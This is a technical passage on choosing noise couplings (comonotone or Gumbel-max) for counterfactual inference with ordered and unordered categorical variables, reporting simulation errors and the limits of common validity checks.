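The choice of method hardly matters for the yes-or-no variable, because both methods use the same coupling when there are only two classes. For ordered classes, the unordered method made the counterfactual error three to six times as large but the fit only slightly worse, so an analyst who looked only at the fit would probably have missed the larger error.

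The opposite mistake, forcing an order on unordered classes, was easier to detect because it worsened the fit. On the single variable with three unordered classes, it raised the error from 0.030 to 0.184. The fit worsened because the ordered method can only shift one score up or down, which is too rigid for classes without an order. A more flexible model with the same coupling, such as a dequantized flow, could fit well and still give the wrong counterfactuals.

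More data did not correct the wrong coupling. As the number of cases grew from 100 to 1,000, the unordered method's fit error for the ordered variable with two causes fell from 0.144 to 0.056, but its counterfactual error fell only from 0.253 to 0.207. For the ordered variable in the chain, the fit error fell from 0.091 to 0.024, while the counterfactual error fell from 0.279 to 0.242. With the right coupling, the counterfactual errors at 1,000 cases were 0.055 and 0.022, respectively.

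Sinnott and colleagues also gave the unordered method the true class probabilities for the variable with two causes. The method's counterfactual error fell only from 0.231 to 0.205, so nearly all of the error came from the coupling. Even with the wrong coupling, the method did better than using the interventional distribution as the counterfactual answer, which ignores what actually happened and gave an error of 0.434.

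They conclude that the type of variable should determine the coupling, with comonotone for ordered classes and Gumbel-max for unordered ones. The experiments support this only in part, because the true mechanisms in the simulations always matched the type of variable. A real treatment may help some people and harm others on an ordered outcome, and then the comonotone coupling is wrong too. An order among the classes is a good reason to reject Gumbel-max, but it doesn't establish that cases keep their ranks, as the comonotone coupling assumes.

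A common check is to compute the counterfactual with no causes changed, which should return the actual outcome. Both methods passed this check perfectly in every experiment, including those with the wrong coupling. Any mechanism that infers the noise from the actual outcome and reuses it with the same causes will return that outcome, so the check can expose programming errors but not a wrong coupling.

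It is more informative to calculate the answer under several couplings that fit the data equally well and compare the results with the bounds. Comparing with the bounds matters most for yes-or-no outcomes, because the comonotone and Gumbel-max couplings always agree on them. For the student who failed without a tutor, both give 0.43, although the true probability could be as high as 0.86.
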